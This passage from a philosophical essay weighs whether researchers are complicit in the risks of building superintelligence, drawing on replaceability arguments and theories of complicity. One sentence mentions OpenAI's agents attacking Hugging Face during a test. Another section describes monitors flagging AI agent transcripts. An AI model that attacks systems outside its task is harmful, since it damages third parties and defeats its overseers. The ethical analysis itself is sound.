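The fact that everyone will eventually die does not justify imposing a risk of death on them, just as it does not justify murder. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky heart surgery also leaves out consent. A dying patient's choice to have a dangerous operation does not permit the surgeon to operate on the whole town.

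A better version of the objection is that AI might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If building AI reduced the total risk in this way, the first premise would be misleading. Estimates of the risk from AI alone cannot settle this, but the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if AI progresses rapidly, and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. These experts, at least, do not expect other threats to be larger than the one AI adds.

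The conditions apply to governments too. A ban on AI could deprive sick people of treatment without their consent, so a government that bans AI also owes them an accountable decision. Ruth imposes nothing on anyone by staying at her university, although she may still have a duty to help the sick in some other way.

### Sincere belief and blame

Many people who build AI believe they are making the world safer. Whether this excuses them depends on what they believe and why. Hansson describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50% chance that it will collapse. The bridge holds, but most people would still say she acted wrongly, because of what she knew when she decided. Similarly, a good outcome from superintelligence would not show that its builders were right to take the risk.

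Suppose a second engineer checks a bridge carefully and has good reason to think it safe, but it collapses because of a flaw nobody could have found. She does not deserve blame, even if her decision was wrong.

An AI researcher who has studied the arguments and honestly puts the risk at one in a million is somewhat like the second engineer. If the true risk is 10%, the researcher may be doing wrong without deserving much blame. But this excuse is weaker because other informed people disagree, and the researcher's salary and shares give a motive to believe that the work is safe. The most optimistic people are also the most likely to take such jobs, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. A researcher who knows all this has a duty to check their risk estimate.

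An employee who shares Hubinger's estimate cannot plead ignorance and needs a justification. According to the departing researcher Jacob Coxon, people at Anthropic believe they must build the technology themselves because no one else will act responsibly. This could justify their work if it is true and if the work lowers the total risk. Sincere belief would not be enough, since staff at several rival companies could believe the same about themselves, and they cannot all be right.

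### Possible harm to AI systems

If AI systems can suffer, people who build them may wrong the systems as well. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, see little reason to think that any existing system is conscious, but take seriously the possibility that companies could soon build a conscious system, perhaps by accident. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2023 estimated at least a 25% chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade. Because software is easy to copy, one mistake could cause a very large number of systems to suffer.

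Experts disagree sharply about this risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent put the chance that the risk is "nothing" at more than 99.999%, while another warned of a "profound moral catastrophe".

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research into AI consciousness. Butlin and Lappas disagree, because the research could help developers avoid creating conscious systems, or prevent suffering in those they do create. But they argue that organisations should develop conscious AI only if this would contribute significantly to understanding or protecting such systems, and only with effective measures to minimise suffering. They add that an organisation that comes to believe it has built a conscious system by accident should generally pause its work and not release the system.

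If an AI system had interests of its own, a duty not to help build it could apply even if it posed no danger to humans. A company might make the system safe for people by confining it, watching it constantly and training it to obey, but each of these could wrong the system. The system also could not have agreed to any of them before it existed.

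## The argument that someone else would do the work anyway

Ruth might accept that building superintelligence under present conditions wrongs people and still take the job because she thinks refusing would protect nobody. She could mean that another researcher would fill the post, that another company would build the technology if hers didn't, or that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. These claims need different evidence. Her company could have many good applicants without a rival close behind it, and even if a rival is close, governments might be able to stop both companies.

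The same claims weaken the case for a duty to help, which assumed that Ruth's work would change the date when advanced AI arrives.

### George the chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. Poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he declines, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

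A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept, since his family gains and the weapons advance more slowly. Williams doubts that this could be right. He objects that utilitarianism leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls the doctrine he rejects "negative responsibility".

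Williams connects this objection with integrity, by which he means more than honesty. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of what his life is about. A theory that requires him to drop it as soon as another man's plans change which choice has the best outcome treats his conviction as a minor preference.

In a companion case, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. He offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a visiting foreigner, shoots the other one. The villagers beg Jim to accept. Williams is less dismissive here of the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, and mainly denies that it is obvious. So integrity need not outweigh every consequence of refusing. Jim's refusal would lead to nineteen more deaths in front of him, while George's would at worst make the research somewhat faster.

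Williams thinks a utilitarian can't justify George's refusal by pointing out that he would be miserable in the laboratory. If taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, George's guilt is irrational by those standards and shouldn't count for much. Williams also doubts that George's choice would influence anyone else, because hardly anyone would hear of it. People are more likely to hear of such choices in AI. For example, newspapers on several continents covered Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

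Integrity gives Ruth a reason to refuse only if she already opposes the work. A researcher who believes that AI will save millions of people keeps her integrity by building it. And if George refused and the keener chemist perfected a weapon, its victims could fairly complain that George had put his integrity before their safety. His integrity seems a good enough reason to decline when the benefit of accepting is small or speculative, but a poor one when the benefit is large and nearly certain.

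### Harms too small to notice

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover described a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch and eats it. The next week the bandits are reluctant to do anyone noticeable harm, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again.

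Glover thought it absurd to excuse the second raid. He proposed that when harm is a matter of degree and it takes 100 acts to cause a noticeable amount, each act causes a hundredth of that harm.

Derek Parfit described a more extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that raises the electric current through a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

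These cases rule out one excuse that AI researchers might offer, that one person's work is too small a part of the project to matter. But they don't cover situations where someone else would do the work instead. Each villager keeps one more bean when a bandit stays at home, whereas someone else will take the laboratory job if George refuses it.

Parfit also discussed two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference on his own, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit answered that they killed him together, and that he would have lived if both had acted differently. The laboratory post would likewise stay empty if George and every willing rival turned it down. Questions about complicity include whether people can share responsibility for a harm that they couldn't have prevented alone.

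### Estimating one person's effect

The philosopher William MacAskill brought replaceability into career advice. In a 2014 paper, "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference", he argued that people can often do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the pay than by working for a charity. This could hold even in a morally controversial industry, because someone else would otherwise do the job and probably wouldn't donate the salary. Oskar Schindler, an extreme example, ran factories for the Nazis, but another owner would probably have produced more for them and saved nobody.

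MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, who founded a careers charity together, later advised against jobs that do serious direct harm in almost all cases, even when the overall benefits seem to outweigh it. Todd also wrote in 2015 that they had overstated how replaceable workers are, because a person who joins a field usually makes it somewhat bigger rather than just taking someone else's place.

Ruth can estimate her net effect by comparing two futures. If she accepts, she does the job and the next candidate does something else. If she declines, the next candidate does the job and she goes on teaching. So her net effect on the speed of AI progress is

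(Ruth at the company + next candidate elsewhere) − (next candidate at the company + Ruth elsewhere).

Suppose that Ruth would speed up AI progress by 0.05% while she held the post, that the next candidate would speed it up by 0.04%, and that her teaching would have no effect on it. We can then estimate how much a year of her work would change the date when advanced AI arrives.

| What would happen to the other candidate, or to the post | Net effect on speed | Arrival of advanced AI |
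|---|---|---|
| The other candidate leaves the field if Ruth accepts | 0.05% − 0.04% = 0.01% | 53 minutes sooner |
| The other candidate joins a rival company and adds 0.03% there | 0.05% − 0.04% + 0.03% = 0.04% | 3.5 hours sooner |
| Nobody else could fill the post | 0.05% | 4.4 hours sooner |
| The other candidate is keener, would have added 0.06%, and leaves the field if Ruth accepts | 0.05% − 0.06% = −0.01% | 53 minutes later |

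The last row describes George's situation. The second row is probably more common in AI, because a researcher who narrowly misses one job at a frontier company is well placed to get another. In that case, Ruth would add nearly as much as if she had no competitor.

### What happens to wages and to other people's willingness

A refusal can also change how many people the companies hire. If Ruth declines, a company has to look harder or pay more. Higher pay draws in some people who would have stayed away, but it also leads companies to hire slightly fewer. If a 1% rise in pay increases the number of willing researchers by s per cent and reduces the number that companies want by d per cent, then one person's refusal shrinks the workforce by

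d / (d + s)

of a person. If d and s are equal, Ruth's refusal removes half a researcher. If the companies have a fixed number of posts and will pay whatever it takes to fill them, d is zero and it removes nobody. If no one else has her skills at any price, s is zero and it removes a whole one.

There is some evidence that s is low for the best researchers. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that AI companies are unusually short of talent, and cites a billion-dollar offer from Meta to one researcher, who turned it down until Meta reportedly added $500 million. A company with an equally good second choice wouldn't have raised its offer. But few people are this hard to replace, and a junior engineer with hundreds of qualified competitors is much easier to replace.

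In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, eleven unnamed experts differ widely on whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance its capabilities. One thinks existing incentives drive capabilities work far more than any extra recruits would. Another thinks such work mainly hastens disaster, and that this outweighs its benefits. A third thinks the effect depends on the work, and that making large models cheaper to train is likely to bring advanced AI closer unless others are doing nearly the same thing. Publishing a result can also have a larger effect than the result itself, because every rival can then build on it.

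Refusals may encourage other refusals. In communist Hungary, many people who worked for the secret police told themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't. During the 1980s, more and more people dared to say no, and they suffered less and less for it. Apparently, those who had thought they were completely replaceable were wrong. Taking a job can have the opposite effect, since each respected scientist who joins an AI company makes joining look more respectable.

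### A small share of a large number

If Ruth speeds up progress by 0.01% for a year, advanced AI arrives a ten-thousandth of a year sooner, or about 53 minutes. At 60 million deaths a year, about 6,000 people die in that time. If AI prevented half of all deaths, her work would save 3,000 people.

It would also leave 53 fewer minutes for safety research. At Ruth's 5% estimate of the risk, losing that time leads to about 4,100 expected deaths if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and about 2,050 if it removes a twentieth. Her work does net harm in the first case and net good in the second, but she makes a difference in both. If any other choice of job could save or endanger a thousand people, the person choosing would think that was the most important fact about the job.

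The assumed 0.01% may be too high. If 10,000 people did all the work in equal shares, each would account for 0.01% before subtracting what others would have done in their place. If others would have done half of Ruth's share, she would shift the date by 26 minutes, and all the numbers of lives would halve. For many people the true figure must be even lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower before it stopped mattering by ordinary standards.

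The expected effect of 53 minutes of one person's work need not be smaller even if a company waits for a quarterly meeting or for a data centre to open before it releases a model. If those 53 minutes have about one chance in 2,500 of moving the decision a quarter earlier, they bring the date forward by 53 minutes on average. Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high, and gave the example of engineers who design nuclear reactors.

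The main weakness of the calculation is that Ruth is very unsure whether the difference she makes is good, though she can be fairly confident that she makes one. That uncertainty gives her a reason to look for work whose effect is more clearly good, but it doesn't make her choice trivial.

### "Better us than someone careless"

People who apply this argument to companies add that the replacement would be worse. A commenter on Ben and Lawrence's *Debate*, an exchange about whether it is ethical to work at AI capabilities companies, argues that if people who care about safety refuse to help the most careful company, a less careful one will take the lead. The commenter compares these people to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of those scientists joined because they knew that Nazi Germany was working on a bomb too, and they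 learned only later that the Germans were nowhere close.

The comparison supports both sides. The scientists had a serious reason to join, given what they knew, but they were wrong about the race, and their work produced a weapon that other countries soon copied.

The argument can fail if joining a careful company makes it and its competitors hurry. As a rough model, suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful one would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and the careless one 20%, so the total risk is 15%. If good researchers join the careful company and raise its chance of winning to 60%, the total falls to 14%. But the careless company may respond by hurrying, and the careful one may then hurry to keep its lead. If this raises the risk at each company by one percentage point, the total returns to 15%. If it raises each by two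 points, the total is 16%, which is higher than if the researchers had not joined.

So Ruth needs to know that the rival is close, that it is more careless, and that her help won't make both companies less careful. Estimates of all three come partly from people who work at the companies. Lawrence, who was assigned the case against working there in a debate, suggests without offering data that many people joined the Nazis thinking "better me in charge than a real Nazi", and that most people who reason this way are mistaken. Ben, arguing the other side and also without data, doubts that this was common and suspects that most Nazi officials avoided thinking about the question.

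A leading company can also help its rivals without meaning to. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the company's heavy redactions to METR's assessment partly by saying that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good reason for secrecy, but also an admission that progress at a company that considers itself careful can speed up less careful ones. Secrecy only partly prevents this, since staff change jobs and competitors can see what a released model does.

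Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while its head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He may be sincere, and a company that slowed alone might lose its lead. But the more companies publicly prefer a slower race, the weaker the claim that each must race because the others would anyway. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace in September, though he and Amodei differed over how to achieve it, and that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". The obstacles are reaching an agreement and enforcing it, and people can work on both.

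The United States unilaterally left a dangerous race in 1969, when President Nixon ended its programme to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union carried on, as the race argument predicts, and secretly expanded its own programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Yet the United States was no less secure for having stopped, largely because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would find stopping much harder.

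### Whether the technology is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

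People who argue that someone else would do the work anyway mainly cite how often inventors make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that had no contact with each other developed writing, irrigation and bureaucracy.

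Such cases show that few inventors are irreplaceable, but they are weaker evidence about whether societies will use what they could invent. Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts, although they had roads and could have used wheelbarrows. He also objects that the theory can't be disproved, because its defenders can say that any technology people have done without was never decisive, or that people will eventually adopt it.

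Barnett and colleagues consider some apparent exceptions. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it. They think nuclear weapons are the better test because they have no substitute, and many countries built them. They admit that human cloning is a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

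Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although people once thought human cloning was inevitable. *The myth of technological inevitability*, by Karpf, reports that *WIRED* regularly argued between 1997 and 2002 that cloning humans was the future. The reasoning was that if the American government refused to fund the research, a rogue laboratory or perhaps China would do it. People now use almost the same words in arguments about AI.

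Nuclear weapons are also a less clear example than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although many more could build them. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made.

*The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, by the researcher Matthijs Maas, describes other strategically promising technologies, including radiological weapons, that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many observers at the time thought them inevitable. Maas counts about 160 possible cases but says that many need much more study. Some may turn out to be technologies that didn't work or cost too much.

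AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* looks for cases of restraint despite large rewards. It estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet nobody has deployed it on a large scale. But those benefits would be spread across the world, so no single company could collect them. AI companies can charge for each new model within weeks, and governments also expect military advantages from AI. None of the cases of restraint combines such quick profits with such expected military advantages, so they are weak evidence that people could give up AI permanently.

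They are better evidence for delay. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because countries that flout international rules rarely attract the talent and capital that innovation needs, while copying an existing design is comparatively easy. If so, the best time to hold a technology back is before it exists. The researcher Jan Kulveit adds, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, that humanity's ability to coordinate can grow, so past failures to steer technology don't determine what people will manage in future.

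Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay or hasten a technology, which is enough for Ruth's choice to matter. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, whether it arrives before or after researchers learn to control it could determine whether billions of people survive. The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, which shows that the company thinks individual engineers make a difference. Drago considers the advertisement inconsistent with the claim that the technology is inevitable, but the two are compatible because the engineers would make it come sooner.

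### When AI does part of the work

Some of Ruth's work might go to an AI model instead of another person. Anthropic told American regulators that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that the daily amount of code per engineer over the previous three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or say how much of the code is used without human changes. Anthropic sells Claude as a programmer, so the figure also serves as advertising.

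Anthropic also publishes a broader measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

None of this has removed the need for people yet. Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. That growth shrank the average employee's share of the workforce by a factor of more than five.

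If AI made every researcher twice as productive, Ruth's share of the work would stay the same, and a year of her work would still move the date by 53 minutes. Her refusal matters less if AI can do her work, but it matters more if her work is the only part that AI doesn't do.

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and people spent ten of those days choosing what to try and judging the results. AI now does the other 90 days' work in five, so the project takes 15 days. If Ruth's absence makes the human part take a tenth longer, it adds one day, which lengthens the project by nearly 7% instead of the 1% it would have before. If she would have spent her time writing routine code, her absence adds almost no time.

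Anthropic expects something like this concentration. In a report passage quoted by the link blog skybrian, the company argues that even if Claude never develops good taste in research, people who spend most of their time setting direction will each steer far more work than before. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup on a standard exercise in making a piece of training code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

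The gap between measured productivity and measured progress also suggests that coding is no longer the company's main constraint. Engineers contribute 45 times as much code, and staff using the best internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. People may exaggerate how much a tool helps them, and computing power, rather than human judgment, may be the limit. Kwa (2026), working from an earlier figure of eight times as much code, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

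Oversight is a clearer example of work where human choices matter more. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. A person who reads those 50, or decides which transcripts reach a human, has more influence over safety than most of the engineers whose code Claude now writes.

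For now, automation makes it easier to replace a junior programmer and harder to replace someone who sets the direction of research or decides whether a model is safe to release. This may not last. METR found that people still controlled the research at Anthropic and AI mainly assisted them, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Once AI can choose its own research problems and check its own answers, a company could lose many of its scientists without slowing down much. If a researcher waits to refuse until the danger is obvious, the company may no longer need her by then.

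## Complicity: sharing responsibility for what a group does

In February 1945 about 1,000 Allied aircraft carrying around 8,000 men bombed Dresden and started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of civilians. According to the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, just as many people would have died if one plane had not flown. Each airman could therefore say truthfully that he had made no difference. But if that excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and nobody on the planes would be responsible for the fire.

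Ruth would probably make some difference to when superintelligence arrives. But if another researcher would do exactly the same work in her place, she could offer the same excuse as the airmen.

### Kutz's view: taking part is enough

The philosopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for the whole of the wrong it does, whatever difference they made themselves. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, explains this with Kutz's example of a picnic for which I buy the cheese and you buy the wine. Only I bought the cheese, but the picnic is something we both did.

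People take part in this sense only if they intend to do their share of what the group is doing. They do not have to want the result, so an airman who hated the raid but dropped his bombs on schedule still took part in it.

Being accountable in this way does not make each airman a murderer. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that the airmen owed regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war. Someone who spent that night at home in Iowa owed none of this. We would think badly of an airman who said he didn't care about the dead because his own plane had not changed how many died.

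Lawson gives a smaller case. Three people agree to kill a man, and each stabs him once and runs away. He would have survived any two of the wounds, but he dies of all three. If each attacker is responsible only for their own stab wound, nobody is responsible for his death. Kutz's principle avoids this result because each attacker took part in the killing.

Lawson thinks the principle should also cover people who knowingly add to a harm without a common project, such as motorists who contribute to climate change. This matters for AI because the frontier companies are competing with one another. An engineer at OpenAI is accountable for what OpenAI does under Kutz's version, and under Lawson's she may also share responsibility for the danger the whole race creates, provided she knows her work adds to it.

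### Whether complicity requires a causal contribution

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that people are complicit in a wrong only if they affect it. He thinks accomplices bring about wrongs through the people who commit them. If I lend a burglar a crowbar and it is no use to her, I have tried to help and failed. Trying may be wrong, but it doesn't make me her accomplice.

Gardner's view is less lenient than it sounds, because a person can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. If the burglar uses my crowbar, I contribute to the burglary that takes place, even if she could have broken in without it. By the same reasoning, an airman whose bombs fed the firestorm contributed to it, even though the city would have burned without those bombs.

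Kutz (2007) replies in *Causeless complicity* that the law also treats people as accomplices when their help has no effect, for example when someone gives a burglar spare tools that she never needs. He thinks it is enough that the help could have made a difference. His main example is the American government lawyers who wrote memos defending brutal interrogations after the attacks of September 2001. Kutz considers the lawyers tainted by the abuse, even though he thinks much of it would probably have happened without the memos and some of it may have happened before the lawyers wrote them.

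The two views disagree mainly about help that turns out to be useless. Suppose a researcher develops a training method that her company keeps in reserve and never uses. She is complicit in what the company builds according to Kutz, but not according to Gardner. If her method is used to train the model, she has both taken part and contributed, and the more useful question is how much responsibility she bears.

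### How Lepora and Goodin grade complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer the most detailed answer to that question. They distinguish accomplices from people who carry out a wrong together. A getaway driver robs the bank as much as the gunman does, and both are fully responsible. An accomplice only contributes to what others do. A friend of the robbers who has no effect on the robbery is not complicit in it, though the friendship may be objectionable in itself.

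The blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors.

- **Badness:** how bad the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, and knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the act they contributed to was wrong.
- **Contribution:** chiefly how essential the help was, but also how close it came to the wrong, whether the accomplice could have undone it, and whether they helped make the plan or just followed it.
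- **Shared purpose:** how far the accomplice wanted what the wrongdoers wanted.

Lepora and Goodin judge how essential a contribution is by considering the different ways the wrong could come about and how likely each is. Suppose a company will reach superintelligence by one of three methods, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If Ruth's research is necessary only for the second, her contribution is essential in 30% of cases.

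*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives their formula as

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

where R is responsibility, B is badness, C is contribution and S is shared purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint makes an essential contribution to the robbery. But she doesn't act voluntarily, so R is zero and she deserves no blame.

### Six people at one company

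Suppose a frontier AI company is doing something gravely wrong by trying to build superintelligence under present conditions. Six people help it in different ways.

The pretraining researcher believes in the company's goal and designs the long first stage of training, which gives a model most of its abilities. The recruiter persuades scientists to join and is fairly enthusiastic himself. The safety researcher wishes nobody were building superintelligence yet, and took the job to make it less dangerous. The data labeller is a mathematician who grades a model's answers for a contractor that won't name its client. The shareholder bought a few shares from another investor and cares only about their price. The cleaner works in the company's offices and needs the wages.

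In the table, each factor runs from 0 to 1, and badness is 1 for everyone. The numbers only illustrate how the formula works.

| Role | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame | Rank by formula | Rank on Kutz's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Recruiter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 2 | 2 |
| Data labeller | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 3 | 6 |
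| Safety researcher | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 4 | 3 |
| Shareholder | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.008 | 5 | 4 |
| Cleaner | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 6 | 5 |

Kutz does not rank these roles. The last column follows his discussion of a company that sells landmines and Lawson's development of it. The vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, perhaps by praising how destructive they are, so she can't do her job without adopting the company's goal. An engineer can tell himself that he only makes control modules. A shipping clerk is further still from the company's purpose. Lawson concludes that people are more accountable the more closely their role commits them to the group's goal. How hard they work matters little, so a clerk on twelve-hour shifts is less to blame than a vice-president who comes in occasionally to make decisions.

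At the AI company, the pretraining researcher's whole job is to make models more capable, and the recruiter has to convince others that the project is worth joining. Both accounts therefore rank these two highest. Lepora and Goodin might not place the pretraining researcher on the scale of complicity at all, because if training the model is part of the wrong, she is committing it jointly with the company's leaders rather than helping them commit it.

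The two accounts disagree most about the data labeller. She doesn't know whose project she is working on, so she can hardly intend to take part in it, and Kutz's principle may not apply to her. Lepora and Goodin would look at what her work achieves and what she should have found out. A mathematician paid by a secretive client to correct a model's proofs could probably guess that she is making some company's model more capable. That seems a good reason to hold her partly responsible, especially since companies could otherwise free people of responsibility just by telling them less.

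The safety researcher ranks higher on Kutz's view because she intentionally does her part in making a superintelligence that the company can use. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether her work adds to the danger, which her good intentions can't settle. If her work mostly reduces the danger, she contributes little to the wrong. But if her methods also make the models easier to sell and let the company grow faster, her contribution might be 0.1. Her blame would then be 0.1, twice the data labeller's.

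The shareholder ranks above the cleaner on both accounts. He ranks higher on one because he is a part-owner who gains only if the company succeeds, whereas the cleaner could do the same work at a bank. He ranks higher on the formula mainly because his purchase supports the share price, which helps the company slightly more than the cleaning does.

The formula gives a strange result if the shareholder longs for superintelligence. A shared purpose of 0.8 raises his blame from 0.008 to about 0.65, close to the recruiter's, although he still contributes almost nothing, because the formula adds blame for a shared purpose separately, however small the contribution. Enthusiasm may make a contribution worse, but it should not count for so much more than the contribution itself. The four factors are more useful as a checklist than as a sum.

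### The problem of many hands

Large organisations divide work so finely that it can be hard to find anyone to hold responsible for the result. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson named this difficulty the "problem of many hands". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* gives a stricter definition, on which the problem arises when a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but no individual can.

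The division of labour in AI companies makes this problem more likely. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) observes that engineers may think they are responsible only for a particular product's quality and safety, and managers for revenue. If so, no one takes responsibility for wider harms to society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits other barriers to accountability in computing, which Helen Nissenbaum listed in a 1996 paper. For example, developers can dismiss a fault as an unavoidable bug, or people can blame the computer.

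AI systems add a further difficulty because they can behave in ways their makers neither foresaw nor controlled. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that society must either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues instead that AI leaves too many people responsible. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he would wrong the parents if he told them the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he was careful.

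Kiener generalises from this that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. They need not have done anything wrong. Being answerable means owing an explanation to the victims, not deserving blame or punishment.

In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors register a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it. He rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each extra person leaves a smaller slice for the others.

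Testers, designers, safety consultants, regulators and executives may also have contributed, and each had a duty to guard against crashes. It would be impractical to question them all, but unfair to single out a few arbitrarily. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to take responsibility, so that others could fairly hold that person to account. The head of an AI company might do this for its models.

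Critics can reply that a gap remains if nobody deserves blame. Kiener answers that once people have a fair way of demanding explanations, they may not need blame unless the explanations reveal a fault. That seems too optimistic, because the family of someone killed by a faulty system may want compensation or a change in the law, and a company can easily apologise. But Kiener is right that many people still owe explanations after an accident nobody foresaw, and those explanations may show who ignored a warning.

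His account also applies to replaceability. Suppose Carol had written a backup program that would have caused the crash if Dan's settings had not done so first. Kiener says that only Dan is answerable, because the backup did nothing. Similarly, the researcher who would have taken Ruth's job is not answerable for the effects of Ruth's work, and Ruth can't pass her responsibility to someone who did not do that work.

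### Past harm and future risk

The lorry driver answers for an accident that has happened, but superintelligence does not exist yet and may never kill anyone. Lawson quotes Tracy Isaacs's objection to Kutz that nobody can be responsible for taking part in a collective act that never happens. Ruth cannot now be complicit in human extinction, and if it did happen, no one would be left to demand an explanation from her.

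She could still be complicit in exposing people to the risk. If exposing them is wrong, the company is already doing something wrong, and a lucky outcome would not make it right, as with Hansson's bridge.

As with Ruth's effect on the date, a small share of the risk can still be large. If 10,000 people together create a 5% chance of killing everyone, each person's equal share is 41,000 expected deaths. On Kutz's view, dividing the total this way is a mistake because each contributor is accountable for the whole risk.

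People also have duties to guard against harm. A tester who skips a safety test on a new model fails her duty even if the model turns out to be harmless. We can know that she should run the test without deciding how much blame she would deserve after a disaster.

The people who trained OpenAI's agents, set up the test and designed the monitoring all had a part in the agents' attack on Hugging Face. They owe Hugging Face an explanation, even if none of them was careless.

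### Does complicity condemn everyone?

A critic might object that this idea of complicity covers far too many people. An AI company depends on the firm that supplies its electricity, the café where its staff have lunch and the teacher who taught its chief scientist algebra. Its customers pay for its research. If all of them are complicit, calling someone complicit no longer seems like a serious accusation.

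Lepora and Goodin's factors exclude many of these people. The teacher could not have known what her pupil would do, so her responsibility is zero. The café's contribution is close to zero, since the staff could bring their own lunch. Lawson adds that people can justify a remote contribution fairly easily. The shipping clerk in his example almost certainly has a good enough justification if he has a family to support and few other jobs open to him, and so does the cleaner in the same position.

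Kutz's principle is more exposed to the objection because it makes even minor participants accountable for everything the group does. But it would condemn everyone only if every degree of complicity called for the same response, and what participants owe can vary. The cleaner might owe a moment's thought about whom she works for, while the pretraining researcher might owe the public a detailed defence of her work.

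### Clean hands and good results

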